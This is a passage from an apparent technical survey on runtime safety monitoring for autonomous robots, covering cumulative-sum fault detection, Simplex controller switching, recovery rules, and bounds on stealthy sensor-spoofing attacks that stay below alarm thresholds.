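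*Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* explains that computing times also often have a long tail, which makes it hard to find a tight upper bound, and that a cautious bound is usually far too pessimistic. It proposes measuring how a missed deadline affects the whole system, since a delay during steady motion may matter much less than one during a critical manoeuvre. If one warehouse image in 10,000 took an extra 0.4 s to process, the delay would occur about 29 times a shift. It would be harmless with six metres of clear floor ahead but would use up the whole detection allowance with 1.5 m.

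Simple checks take very little of the time available to detect a fault. *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kaczmarek) describes a rover's safety supervisor that compares quantities such as speed and motor current with fixed limits. The check and any override took 0.35 ms at the median and 0.48 ms at the 99th percentile, in a 2 ms control cycle. At 500 cycles a second, about five checks a second would take longer than 0.48 ms, so the 99th percentile is not a worst case. A camera-based detector is likely to spend much longer waiting for enough faulty images than doing the calculation.

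### The cumulative sum test

A detector that looks at one image at a time has to wait for a single extreme score. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up weaker evidence from several observations. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set it out in a form that works as follows:

1. Engineers estimate how the anomaly score x is distributed in normal operation, f₀(x), and after a fault, f₁(x).
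2. For each new score, the monitor computes ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]. This is positive if the score is more typical of a fault and negative if it is more typical of normal operation.
3. The monitor adds ℓ(x) to a running total W. If the result is below zero, it resets W to zero.
4. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the warehouse robot's score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises the mean to 2. Then ℓ(x) = 2x − 2. The table shows W over three normal images and six faulty ones, with a threshold of 12.6.

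| Image | Score x | ℓ(x) | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, normal | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2, normal | 1.4 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3, normal | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4, faulty | 2.1 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5, faulty | 1.2 | +0.4 | 2.6 |
| 6, faulty | 3.0 | +4.0 | 6.6 |
| 7, faulty | 2.4 | +2.8 | 9.4 |
| 8, faulty | 1.8 | +1.6 | 11.0 |
| 9, faulty | 2.6 | +3.2 | 14.2 |

The alarm comes on the sixth faulty image, although no single score is unusual. A detector that judged each image separately would need a threshold of about 4.5 to limit false alarms to one per shift. After the same fault, only 0.6 per cent of images would score above that threshold, so the alarm would take 161 images on average, or 16 seconds.

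The single-image test is better for large faults. Xie and colleagues note that it gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. If a fault raised the mean score to 6, the test would detect it on the first image 93 per cent of the time, while this CUSUM would usually need two images. Engineers could run both tests and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

CUSUM is closely related to the betting monitor in the previous section. If the monitor multiplies its wealth by f₁(x)/f₀(x) after each observation, the logarithm of its wealth changes by ℓ(x). Resetting W to zero keeps the wealth from falling below 1, so a long normal period does not delay the alarm. The reset also weakens the guarantee, because a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, and engineers can control only how long that takes on average.

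### Why the delay grows as ln(γ)/D

Let γ be the mean number of observations between false alarms (not the earlier discount factor). Let D be the average value of ℓ(x) after a fault, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of faulty and normal scores. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, D is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of two standard deviations gives D = 2.

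In normal operation, W tends to fall back to zero, and it can reach h only through an unlucky run of high scores. The chance of such a run shrinks as e⁻ʰ, so a threshold of h = ln γ is enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. After a fault, W rises by about D per observation. The delay is therefore roughly

ln(γ)/D observations.

Page devised CUSUM without proving that it was the best available test. Lorden (1971) gave the first proof of this kind in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. Lorden measured delay pessimistically, averaging over what happens after the change but assuming the least helpful observations before it. He showed that, by this measure, CUSUM's delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits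 Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at any false alarm rate.

Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* uses a less pessimistic measure, the average delay given that no false alarm has come first. Xie and colleagues show that the same ln(γ)/D law holds for both measures. Adding up the same independent scores in a different way therefore cannot shorten the delay much, and engineers who need a faster alarm have to change something else.

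In this formula, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so with D = 2, making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only 2.3 observations to the delay. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the fault's size, so halving the shift from two standard deviations to one multiplies the delay by four.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a shift at observation 500 of only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted sooner, but it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

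### The warehouse robot at two speeds

With one false alarm per shift, γ is 288,000 and ln γ is 12.6. For a fault that shifts the score by two standard deviations, the average delay is 12.6/2 ≈ 6.3 observations. At 1.5 m/s the robot has time for only three, so it would usually hit the obstacle before it could stop.

At 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 0.33 m to brake. That leaves 1.17 m, which it covers in 1.17 s. Processing takes 0.2 s of that time, and the remainder allows nine observations, enough to detect the average fault.

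Changes other than slowing down could also make the average alarm come in time. The table shows how far each quantity would have to change on its own.

| Quantity | Present value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Clear floor ahead | 1.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Mean time between false alarms | One shift | 40 seconds |
| Smallest fault to detect | 2 standard deviations | 2.9 standard deviations |

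Accepting more false alarms is the worst choice, because it would mean about 700 needless stops per shift. Uber faced a similar trade-off with the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. For the warehouse robot, reducing the top speed by about a quarter seems much better.

A faster camera might also help. At 30 images a second, the robot would have time for nine observations even at full speed. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes (1992)* proposes sampling at a constant rate until CUSUM gives a warning, then collecting data as fast as possible until the warning clears or the process stops. If the warehouse robot switched from 10 to 30 images a second once W reached 4, its average detection time would fall from 0.63 s to about 0.34 s, just over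 the 0.3 s available. But images taken a thirtieth of a second apart often share the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula gives an average delay, but a safety case depends on how often the alarm will be late. With a threshold of 12.6, about 4 per cent of two-standard-deviation faults would raise the alarm within three observations and about 85 per cent within nine. Catching 99 per cent would take about 15 observations, which would limit the robot to 0.77 m/s, roughly half its normal speed and well below the 1.16 m/s limit based on the average delay.

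The law is also an approximation, accurate only when false alarms are very rare and delays are long. At h = 12.6 the true average delay is nearer seven observations than six, because the alarm has to wait for a whole observation and W usually overshoots the threshold. However, that threshold is stricter than necessary, since false alarms would come only about once in five shifts. Engineers can simulate the test with recorded scores and lower the threshold accordingly.

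Dependence between observations is a more serious problem, because the standard result assumes that each score is independent of the last. A burst of high scores, like the one from the sunlit roof window, will almost certainly make CUSUM raise an alarm, whatever value of γ the engineers chose. Dependence can also slow detection, since seven nearly identical faulty images may contain little more evidence than one.

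Engineers must also decide in advance what a fault looks like. The test in the example adds 2x − 2 for each score, so if a fault raises the mean score to 1 instead of 2, W has no tendency to rise and the alarm may take a very long time. A test designed for a shift of one would detect such faults in about 25 observations, but it would take 8.4 observations instead of 6.3 to detect a shift of two.

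Even a well-designed test can be too slow for a gradual drift. In the earlier example of a drifting camera, the residual settled at 2 cm, or 0.4 standard deviations. For that shift, D is 0.08 and the average delay is about 157 observations, or almost 16 seconds, but the distance error passes the tolerated 0.2 m after about two seconds. A comparison with the laser scanner would detect the drift much faster because it shows the full error instead of the 2 cm left after filtering. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by keeping the scores just low enough that W never builds up.

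### The margin at which the switch must fire

The state-based trigger in a Simplex architecture normally fires when the fallback has just enough room left to keep the robot safe. That is too late if the observations may already be wrong. For example, if the camera freezes when the robot is exactly one braking distance from a rack, the robot will be too close to stop by the time the anomaly detector raises an alarm.

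The state-based trigger therefore has to preserve enough room for the detector to work. For the warehouse robot, it should fire when the reported distance falls to

v²/2b + vT + e,

where T is the full delay and e is the largest error in the distance estimate during normal operation. Seven observations and 0.2 s of processing give T = 0.9 s. With an error of 0.2 m, the switching distance at full speed is 0.75 + 1.35 + 0.2 = 2.3 m. At 1.0 m/s it is 1.43 m, just within the clear floor the robot can count on.

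The same problem affects Fallback-Safe MPC, whose safety proof needs an alarm in the first faulty cycle. To allow for a delay of seven cycles, its planner would have to keep a fallback available through seven more commands based on faulty estimates.

Estimation can also add delay. Al-Eryani notes that an estimator that uses a window of L measurements may recover the state only as it was L − 1 steps earlier. For the warehouse robot, a window of four images would introduce a lag of 0.3 s, which is all the time allowed for detection at full speed. Tuning the monitor for a particular false alarm rate also widens its switching margin, which uses some of the same limited space.

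If engineers overestimate the error, the switch fires too early and the robot stops unnecessarily. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction (2026)* addresses this in a simulated five-joint robot arm. Its monitor tracks the set of joint angles possible given the measurement errors, and checks whether any of them would take the arm into a forbidden area. The monitor must regularly simplify the set to keep the computation manageable, but each simplification makes the set slightly larger. Choosing the simplification method by predicting its effect a few steps ahead led to significantly fewer false alarms than always using the same method. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer.

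### How often the monitor has to check

Engineers can work out how often a monitor must run by including the interval between checks in the safety proof. Slagel, White and colleagues do this for uncrewed aircraft in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They assume up to τ seconds may pass between checks, and treat the main controller as a black box with a limited speed.

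The proof has three parts. The first shows that the aircraft starts in a safe state. The second shows that it remains safe under the main controller until the next check, and that if this check fails, the aircraft is in a state the fallback can handle. The third shows that the fallback, starting from any such state, keeps the aircraft safe. A computer proof assistant checks all three.

One of their examples has two aircraft flying towards each other, each at a speed of at most V. The fallback moves one of them sideways with acceleration A until they are a distance s apart. Starting from no sideways speed, this takes √(2s/A) seconds. The main controller may continue only while the distance between them exceeds

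s + 2V(τ + √(2s/A)).

If V is 10 m/s, A is 2.5 m/s² and s is 20 m, the sideways manoeuvre takes four seconds and the switching distance is 100 m plus 20 m for every second between checks. With two checks a second, the switching distance would be 110 m. The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2s/A), which is four seconds here.

In another example, one aircraft follows another and must not get too close. Slagel and colleagues discovered during the proof that τ could be no longer than the time needed to brake from the highest permitted speed to the lowest. A formal proof can therefore expose a timing requirement that the designers had not thought to write down.

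In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) divide the problem into two properties. The monitor must check often enough that it cannot miss a dangerous state, and the fallback must return the machine to a low level of risk within a fixed time, without letting it pass through the highest level. They use software to generate the proofs.

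Nigam and Talcott define four risk levels for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, based on how much distance the car has beyond its stopping distance. The extra distance is proportional to speed, so the boundaries between levels almost coincide when the car is nearly stationary. A slight acceleration could then take the car from the lowest level to the highest between two checks. To prevent this, they also assign the lowest level to any car that is moving very slowly or is far from the crossing.

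Their example of one car following another shows how to allow for wrong measurements. The lowest risk level requires enough distance for the car to react three checks late. At that level, the monitor can misjudge the risk twice in a row before the car breaks its safe-distance rule. At the next level it can be wrong once, and at the level after that it has to be right every time.

The same reasoning applies to detection delay. A warehouse monitor that checks an image every 0.1 s but needs seven faulty images to raise an alarm can miss a fault for six checks in a row. A proof that assumes a correct judgement every 0.1 s would not cover this monitor. Engineers should base the proof on the time to a reliable alarm, not the interval between images.

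### Kaczmarek's bound for an imperfect monitor

A proof based on the longest possible delay does not work for CUSUM, whose delay has no maximum because an unlucky series of low scores can always postpone the alarm. Kaczmarek's 2026 article in *Neurocomputing*, *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops*, uses probabilities instead. As Al-Eryani describes it, the article treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor whose missed-detection rate, false alarm rate and distribution of delays have been measured. From these it derives an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period.

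A simplified calculation for the warehouse robot shows why the distribution of delays matters. Suppose a perception fault occurs in one mission in 1,000, the detector never responds to 5 per cent of faults, and a fraction L of the remaining alarms come too late. With 96 missions per shift, the expected number of faults without a timely alarm is

96 × 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95L).

At 1.0 m/s, L is about 0.15 and the result is 0.018 per shift, or one such fault every 54 shifts. Late alarms account for almost three-quarters of the total, so a safety case that considered only missed detections would greatly underestimate the risk. At 0.77 m/s, L falls to 0.01 and the interval rises to about 175 shifts. Not every fault without a timely alarm would cause a collision, because the robot often has more than 1.5 m of clear floor ahead. A complete calculation would also include the harm the fallback might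 cause after false alarms.

Showing that at most 1 per cent of alarms are late takes 299 staged faults with no late alarm, the same number of trials as testing a fallback. The trials would have to include the weak faults that take longest to detect, because a test made up mainly of covered lenses and blank images would make the monitor look faster than it is. The bound would still not cover deliberate attacks, which have no measurable rate.

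## Handing control over and giving it back

Once an alarm has started the fallback, the robot needs rules for whether and when to resume normal control. It may drive on with a faulty camera if it resumes too readily, but every false alarm will end a mission if it never resumes.

### The switch as a state machine

Engineers can write these rules as a state machine, which is a list of modes and the conditions for moving between them. The table gives one for the warehouse robot. W, the running total from the cumulative sum test, usually stays near zero and triggers the fallback when it reaches 12.6.

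| Mode | What the robot does | What ends the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The main controller drives at up to 1.5 m/s | W reaches 4: suspicious |
| Suspicious | The main controller steers, but a limiter slows the robot to 0.75 m/s | W reaches 12.6: fallback. W returns to zero and the camera agrees with the laser scanner: normal |
| Fallback | The robot brakes and stays put | It has stood still for two seconds: returning |
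| Returning | The robot tests its camera and ignores the main controller | It passes: normal. It fails: waiting for help |
| Waiting for help | The robot holds its brake | A person inspects and resets it |

The state-based trigger can also start the fallback from the normal or suspicious mode, for instance when a rack is too close. The robot becomes more cautious on weak evidence but needs stronger evidence to resume.

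### Slowing down before stopping

The suspicious mode gives the robot more time. After the two-standard-deviation fault considered earlier, W reaches 4 in fewer than three images on average. The full alarm takes about seven, which is usually too late if the robot is still at full speed. If the robot starts braking when W reaches 4, it is usually still slowing down when the alarm comes, so it keeps braking and stops within about 1.45 m.

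In normal operation, W would reach 4 by chance about every 28 seconds, or 1,000 times a shift. That is too often to stop the robot fully each time, but if each suspicion clears within half a second, the robot loses about a quarter of a second, which adds up to four minutes a shift.

A frozen video is harder to detect at low speed, so W may fall once the robot slows down. The robot in the table therefore also checks the laser scanner before it speeds up.

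Jäger and colleagues describe another gradual method, called blending, in which the robot executes a weighted average of both controllers' commands and the fallback's weight rises as danger approaches. They warn that the two commands can cancel out. If the main controller steers left around a pallet and the fallback steers right, an equal mix drives the robot straight into it. A speed limit avoids this because only one controller steers.

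A robot may also need responses beyond stopping. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four, which the robot tries in order when it has no acceptable action left: brake, reverse to the last position where it had an acceptable action, search for a new plan, and ask a person to take over. Braking comes first because engineers can verify it in advance. After a perception fault, the robot should probably skip the search for a new plan, which would rely on the same faulty observations. The paper also recommends that developers report both the collision rate and how often the robot uses its fallback, since a robot can avoid collisions by constantly stopping.

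### Why switching back and forth can be unsafe

Two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe when a robot switches between them. Suppose a robot has a heading error x and a sideways error y. In one step, controller A changes (x, y) to (0, 2x), and controller B changes it to (2y, 0). Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they take turns, starting with A from (1, 0), the errors become (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keep doubling.

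Even when the errors don't grow, rapid switching wears out brakes and motors, and the jolts could throw a bin off the warehouse robot. A robot may also break a limit before it settles. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement 2 m wide, so a single large swing could take it off the edge.

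Their remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period during which the fallback must stay in control. The main controller may resume only when that time has passed and its next command would keep the robot in a state from which the fallback can still keep it safe. In the example above, a dwell time of two steps would be enough because either controller removes both errors in that time. The minimum should apply only to the fallback, since a minimum for the main controller could delay an urgent stop.

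Setting separate thresholds for leaving the main controller and returning to it, known as hysteresis, also prevents rapid switching. PROOF's camera gate does this. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues use hysteresis when balancing a pendulum. Their instability index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can certainly recover it. The fallback takes over at 1 and hands back control at 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so the pendulum must first come about two-thirds of the way back from the edge.

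A robot can also wait to switch controllers until several conditions have held for some time. *ELEVATE* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot that leans on a wall to reach high objects. After the robot climbs down, its walking controller may resume only once the body's tilt has stayed at or below 0.20 radians and every joint's speed below 1.0 radian per second for 0.3 seconds. Before the robot leans on the wall, it must meet a longer list of conditions for one second.

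The observations can still be wrong when all of these timing rules are met. When the warehouse robot stands still, a frozen image looks correct because nothing in the scene should change, so the anomaly score falls to normal however long the robot waits. If a low score were enough to resume, the robot would set off, gain speed until the frozen video stood out, and stop again. If it first stopped 2.5 m from a pallet truck and moved 1 m closer on each attempt, it would hit the truck on the third attempt.

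The returning mode therefore needs an active test. The robot could turn a few degrees on the spot, without using up clear floor, and check that the image shifts as expected from the wheel sensor readings. It could also compare its distance estimates with the laser scanner's readings.

### Latching or returning

A system latches if, after one alarm, it stays in the fallback until something outside the monitor resets it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the first Simplex systems worked this way, disabling a faulty controller until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) uses "latched" more loosely, for a system that stays in its fallback until it meets set criteria.

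Many faults persist, which favours latching. Grease stays on a lens until someone wipes it off, so a robot that cannot clean its own camera gains little by trying again. But most alarms are false, which is a reason to return control. In the earlier example, only about 9 per cent of alarms were real, so a latching robot would call someone out needlessly about ten times for every real fault.

If engineers know how often a return test is wrong, they can use it to decide whether the robot should resume. Suppose waiting for a person loses five minutes of work, and resuming with a faulty camera does as much harm, on average, as losing 500 minutes. By the earlier cost rule, the robot should resume only if the probability of a fault is below 5/505, or about 1 per cent. Suppose also that a working camera passes the test 95 per cent of the time and a faulty one passes 5 per cent of the time.

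| Evidence after the alarm | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| No test | 9% |
| Pass | 0.5% |
| Fail | 64% |
| Fail, then pass | 9% |
| Fail, then two passes | 0.5% |

The robot can resume after passing the first test. If it fails and then passes, the results cancel out, and it should call for help or test again. This calculation assumes that test errors are independent. If the test misses a fault once, it may miss it every time, so a person should inspect the robot after a failure or a second alarm in the same mission.

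A robot that repeats its test until it passes will eventually pass with almost any fault. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe the same problem in the checks on a main controller's commands. If each check wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time, and the checks err independently, a controller that keeps proposing unsafe commands has a 40 per cent chance of getting one accepted within 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance within 50. They solve this by working out the whole set of safe commands before the controller chooses one, so the number of attempts no longer matters.

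*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that returns control to its main planner without human intervention. After each recovery manoeuvre, the system checks the main planner's new proposals and hands back control if one is acceptable. Otherwise it plans another recovery, and if it finds no acceptable path, it brakes. This braking does not have to pass the same check as the planned manoeuvres, so it carries less assurance.

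### Return and retraining in the Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues designed their architecture to return control automatically and to correct the main controller while the fallback is running. They give two ways to decide when to return control. One simulates the main controller for several steps and returns control only if it would not trigger the fallback again. The other requires a set distance from the boundary where the fallback takes over.

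While the fallback drives, the main controller, a neural network, runs in "shadow mode", where it outputs commands that the machine doesn't execute. A simulator predicts the result of each command for one step. The network receives a large penalty for commands that would put the machine in a state the fallback couldn't recover from, and it trains on these results before it takes over again.

In one study, a simulated rover drove to a target among 12 fixed obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. Its fallback braked, turned to a safe heading and drove on slowly enough to stop if necessary. At full speed, the fallback took over when an obstacle was less than 0.41 m away, and it could hand back control at 0.81 m. That gap guaranteed at least four time steps before another takeover.

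The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions each time:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the fallback | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

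This retraining on situations the rover had encountered helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the network may have partly learned this particular course.

The other study used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to keep a diabetic patient's blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, and the device cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original network made an unrecoverable error in every run, while the retrained network made none.

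Latching can also be unsafe, as it is in the artificial pancreas. Leaving the pump off protects the patient from low glucose but leaves high glucose untreated, so the fallback is safe only for a limited time and something has to restart the insulin.

How the network learns from its mistakes also matters. In a simpler test with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unrecoverable command during training with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks made unrecoverable errors in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained on their own bad commands, with a penalty, made none. A constrained agent that trains behind a safety filter could have the same problem if its training never includes the consequences of its own choices. The networks in this test were not strictly constrained agents, because their penalties were part of the reward.

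Phan and colleagues say that the return rule does not affect safety, because the fallback can always take over again. This is true under their assumption that both controllers receive the full, correct state. With a frozen camera, the fallback might not take over again in time, and retraining would use false data. Retraining also changes the network's features and actions, so engineers would have to recalibrate any anomaly score that uses them.

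### Waiting for a controller that may recover

Some controllers can adapt to a fault if they have time, but an early takeover prevents this. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026), a learned controller for a simulated spacecraft works out which actuator fault has occurred and compensates for it. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. A standard controller that took no account of faults recovered from none.

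Shojaei found that a latching safety system could shut out even this capable controller. He fixed this with a recovery deadline based on conformal prediction and a takeover rule that allows for adaptation. The controller then remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the safety system still caught failures to recover.

The simplest way to set such a deadline is to time the controller's recoveries in, for example, 99 test runs and use the 95th shortest time. If a new recovery is of the same kind as those in the tests, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of taking longer than that. If the controller hasn't recovered by the deadline, the fallback takes over.

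This limit covers only needless takeovers and does not account for the danger of waiting. The method is safe only if the fallback can still recover the machine at any time up to the deadline. It also requires future faults to resemble those in the test runs. Outside its original training range, Shojaei's controller recovered from only 57–67 per cent of faults, even after retraining. The safety system must also detect whether the machine has recovered, which is easier when an actuator has failed than when the sensors have.

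*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses a model of the machine's motion instead of a statistical deadline. It lets the main controller keep control only while a certified switch to recovery remains possible. It chooses among the permitted moments to switch based on how recoverable the machine is, how much better recovery would be than carrying on, and how abrupt the handover would be. Engineers could combine the two methods by switching at the statistical deadline or the last certified moment, whichever comes first.

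Waiting also gives the main controller more time to make the situation worse. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have stronger commands available than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it cannot undo what that controller did. Recovery also needs a time limit. In *SCRAMPPI* (2026), the limit counts down from the start of recovery and does not restart at each control update, so the deadline can't keep moving back.

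At full speed, the warehouse robot cannot wait for its camera to recover, because it would travel 4.5 m during three seconds of dazzling sunlight. Once it has stopped, waiting does little harm, so it could let the glare pass and call for help only if the glare lasts beyond a set deadline.

### InFeR, a robot that backs away and then asks for help

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) presents a recovery method for robots that have learned by imitation to navigate by camera. The detector scores how far the controller's internal features depart from their usual distribution, and produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that raised the score.

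InFeR divides the heatmap into left, centre and right. If the problem is on one side, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. If the image still looks abnormal after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help.

The researchers tested InFeR on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot and compared it with a version that chose its recovery movements at random. Each figure in the table is the number of successes in 20 trials. A trial counted as a success if the robot recovered or, when recovery was impossible, asked for help.

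| Problem | Right response | InFeR | Random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out camera | Ask for help | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 19 | 15 |
| Local blockage | Recover | 15 | 11 |
| Obstacle suddenly moving close by | Recover | 17 | 11 |

Twenty trials are too few to establish a difference for any one problem. But InFeR succeeded in 51 of the 60 trials with obstacles or blockages, compared with 37 for random movements, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In some local blockages, false signals in the heatmap steered the robot back into the place it was trying to leave. With InFeR, the robot also completed a 300 m route through a cluttered building and a park without human help.

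InFeR is better suited to getting a robot unstuck than to protecting people near one. When the camera went black, the robot tried to recover first and took five seconds to ask for help. It was moving without sight, and replaying earlier movements in reverse is safe only if nobody has stepped behind it. The warehouse robot should stop first and move only if another sensor shows that the floor is clear.

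### Keeping one failure from disabling everything

The switch is useless if the fault that disables the main controller also disables the monitor or the fallback. One basic requirement is Wan and colleagues' "no-bypass" rule, which lets the main controller command the motors only through the safety check. Their upper limit on the risk then holds whatever commands the main controller sends, even if someone replaces that controller during a run.

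Nesti and colleagues built such a system on a single computer chip. A program called a hypervisor divides the chip into two isolated virtual machines, each with its own processor cores, memory and devices. One runs the neural network on ordinary Linux. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, reads the safety-critical sensors and drives the motors. The neural network can only write proposed commands to a shared buffer, and the second virtual machine uses or rejects them.

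The monitor checks timing as well as safety. On the pendulum, it can switch to the fallback if no new command has arrived from the neural network, so a late command need not leave the pendulum without control. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 ms, just inside the 4 ms limit, but those cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation, so slower ones may well occur.

Nesti and colleagues also used the design on a wheeled rover that followed a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe side limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. The speed limits lifted automatically, but the stop was latched, so an operator had to acknowledge it before the neural network could resume.

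The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system ordered a stop within one 100 ms scanner cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the safe side limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course without a collision.

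These tests are demonstrations with too few trials to estimate a failure rate. The "attack" was an input that the researchers had built into the neural network's side, so it did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Several of the researchers have financial ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.

The rover's neural network, monitor and fallback all use distances from the same laser scanner. If the scanner froze and kept reporting a clear corridor, isolating the software would not help. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but leave it out of their study. Both virtual machines also share one chip, so a hardware failure could stop them together.

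For the warehouse robot, the fallback should have its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes. The brakes should also engage if the monitor stops sending a regular signal, so that a crashed monitor has the same effect as an alarm. A balancing robot such as Digit would have to lower itself in a controlled way instead of braking.

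## Attacks that stay below the alarm threshold

A stealthy attack manipulates the robot's observations while keeping the detector's score below the alarm threshold. The detection rate for such an attack is zero by definition, so engineers can instead judge a detector by how much harm an attacker could do without raising an alarm.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Murguia and Ruths assume a nearly worst-case attacker, who knows the model of the machine, the filter, the commands and the detector's settings, reads every measurement as it arrives, and can replace all of them. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, also assume the attacker has full knowledge of the vehicle's hardware and software, but they allow interference with only one sensor at a time, because reaching several sensors on a moving vehicle is difficult. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits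 of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who starts with no model and learns one by eavesdropping.

Al-Eryani distinguishes between attackers who create real conditions, attackers who falsify some of the measurements, and attackers who tamper with the machine itself. In the warehouse, the first might push a trolley in front of the robot, the second might alter its distance readings, and the third might weaken its brakes. The photograph of empty floor counts as falsifying a measurement because it makes the distance estimate wrong. The bounds that follow all concern falsified measurements.

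### How much error a threshold permits

The chi-squared test checks each image separately and raises an alarm if the normalised squared residual z exceeds a threshold α. If z stays just below α on every image, a residual of nearly √α standard deviations can persist indefinitely without raising an alarm, and the filter will use it each time.

Limiting the warehouse robot to one false alarm per shift requires a threshold of about 25.1 for its two measurements. An attacker could then make each distance reading about five standard deviations, or 0.25 m, longer than predicted without triggering the alarm. The filter moves its estimate halfway towards each reading, so the estimate could gain 0.125 m of error per image, or 1.25 m per second.

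CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, allows a smaller persistent error. In Murguia and Ruths's version, the running total changes by z − b with each observation and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold τ. In normal operation, z averages the number of measurements, so the allowance b must be larger than that number to keep the total from climbing without a fault. An attacker can raise the total to just below τ once, but z must then average no more than b to avoid an alarm. This lowers the largest persistent residual from √α to √b standard deviations.

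Murguia and Ruths prove that the resulting error in the state estimate eventually stays below

K√α for the single-observation test and K√b for CUSUM,

where K depends on the filter, the normal noise and how quickly old errors die away. The ratio of the two bounds is √(α/b). With two measurements and b close to 2, they describe the single-observation bound as at least twice as large, but their formula gives 1.5 for a false alarm rate of 10 per cent and 2.1 for a rate of 1 per cent. In a simulated chemical reactor with three measurements, they used a larger b of 6 and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The ratio was then 1.28, so CUSUM lowered the bound by about a fifth.

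CUSUM's advantage grows as false alarms become rarer, because α has to rise while b can stay the same. For the warehouse robot, with b at 2.5 and one false alarm per shift, the ratio is about 3.2. CUSUM is also harder to exploit in practice, because the attacker must know the current running total to use all the room below τ, and the monitor never transmits that total. Murguia and Ruths assume the attacker knows it, to get a worst case.

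However, the bounds exist only for a machine whose old errors die away by themselves. A reactor tends to return to its equilibrium temperature, but an error in a robot's estimated distance from a rack persists until a good measurement corrects it. If the machine is unstable, the error can grow without limit. The table gives the largest undetected distance error for the warehouse robot, with each test set to one false alarm per shift (a τ of about 52 for CUSUM).

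| Time since the attack began | Single-image test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.25 m | 0.27 m |
| 1 s | 1.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 5 s | 6.3 m | 2.4 m |

With either test, the error can exceed the tolerated 0.2 m by the second image. CUSUM greatly reduces the drift during a long attack but does not keep the fallback plan valid.

### Plotting harm against false alarms

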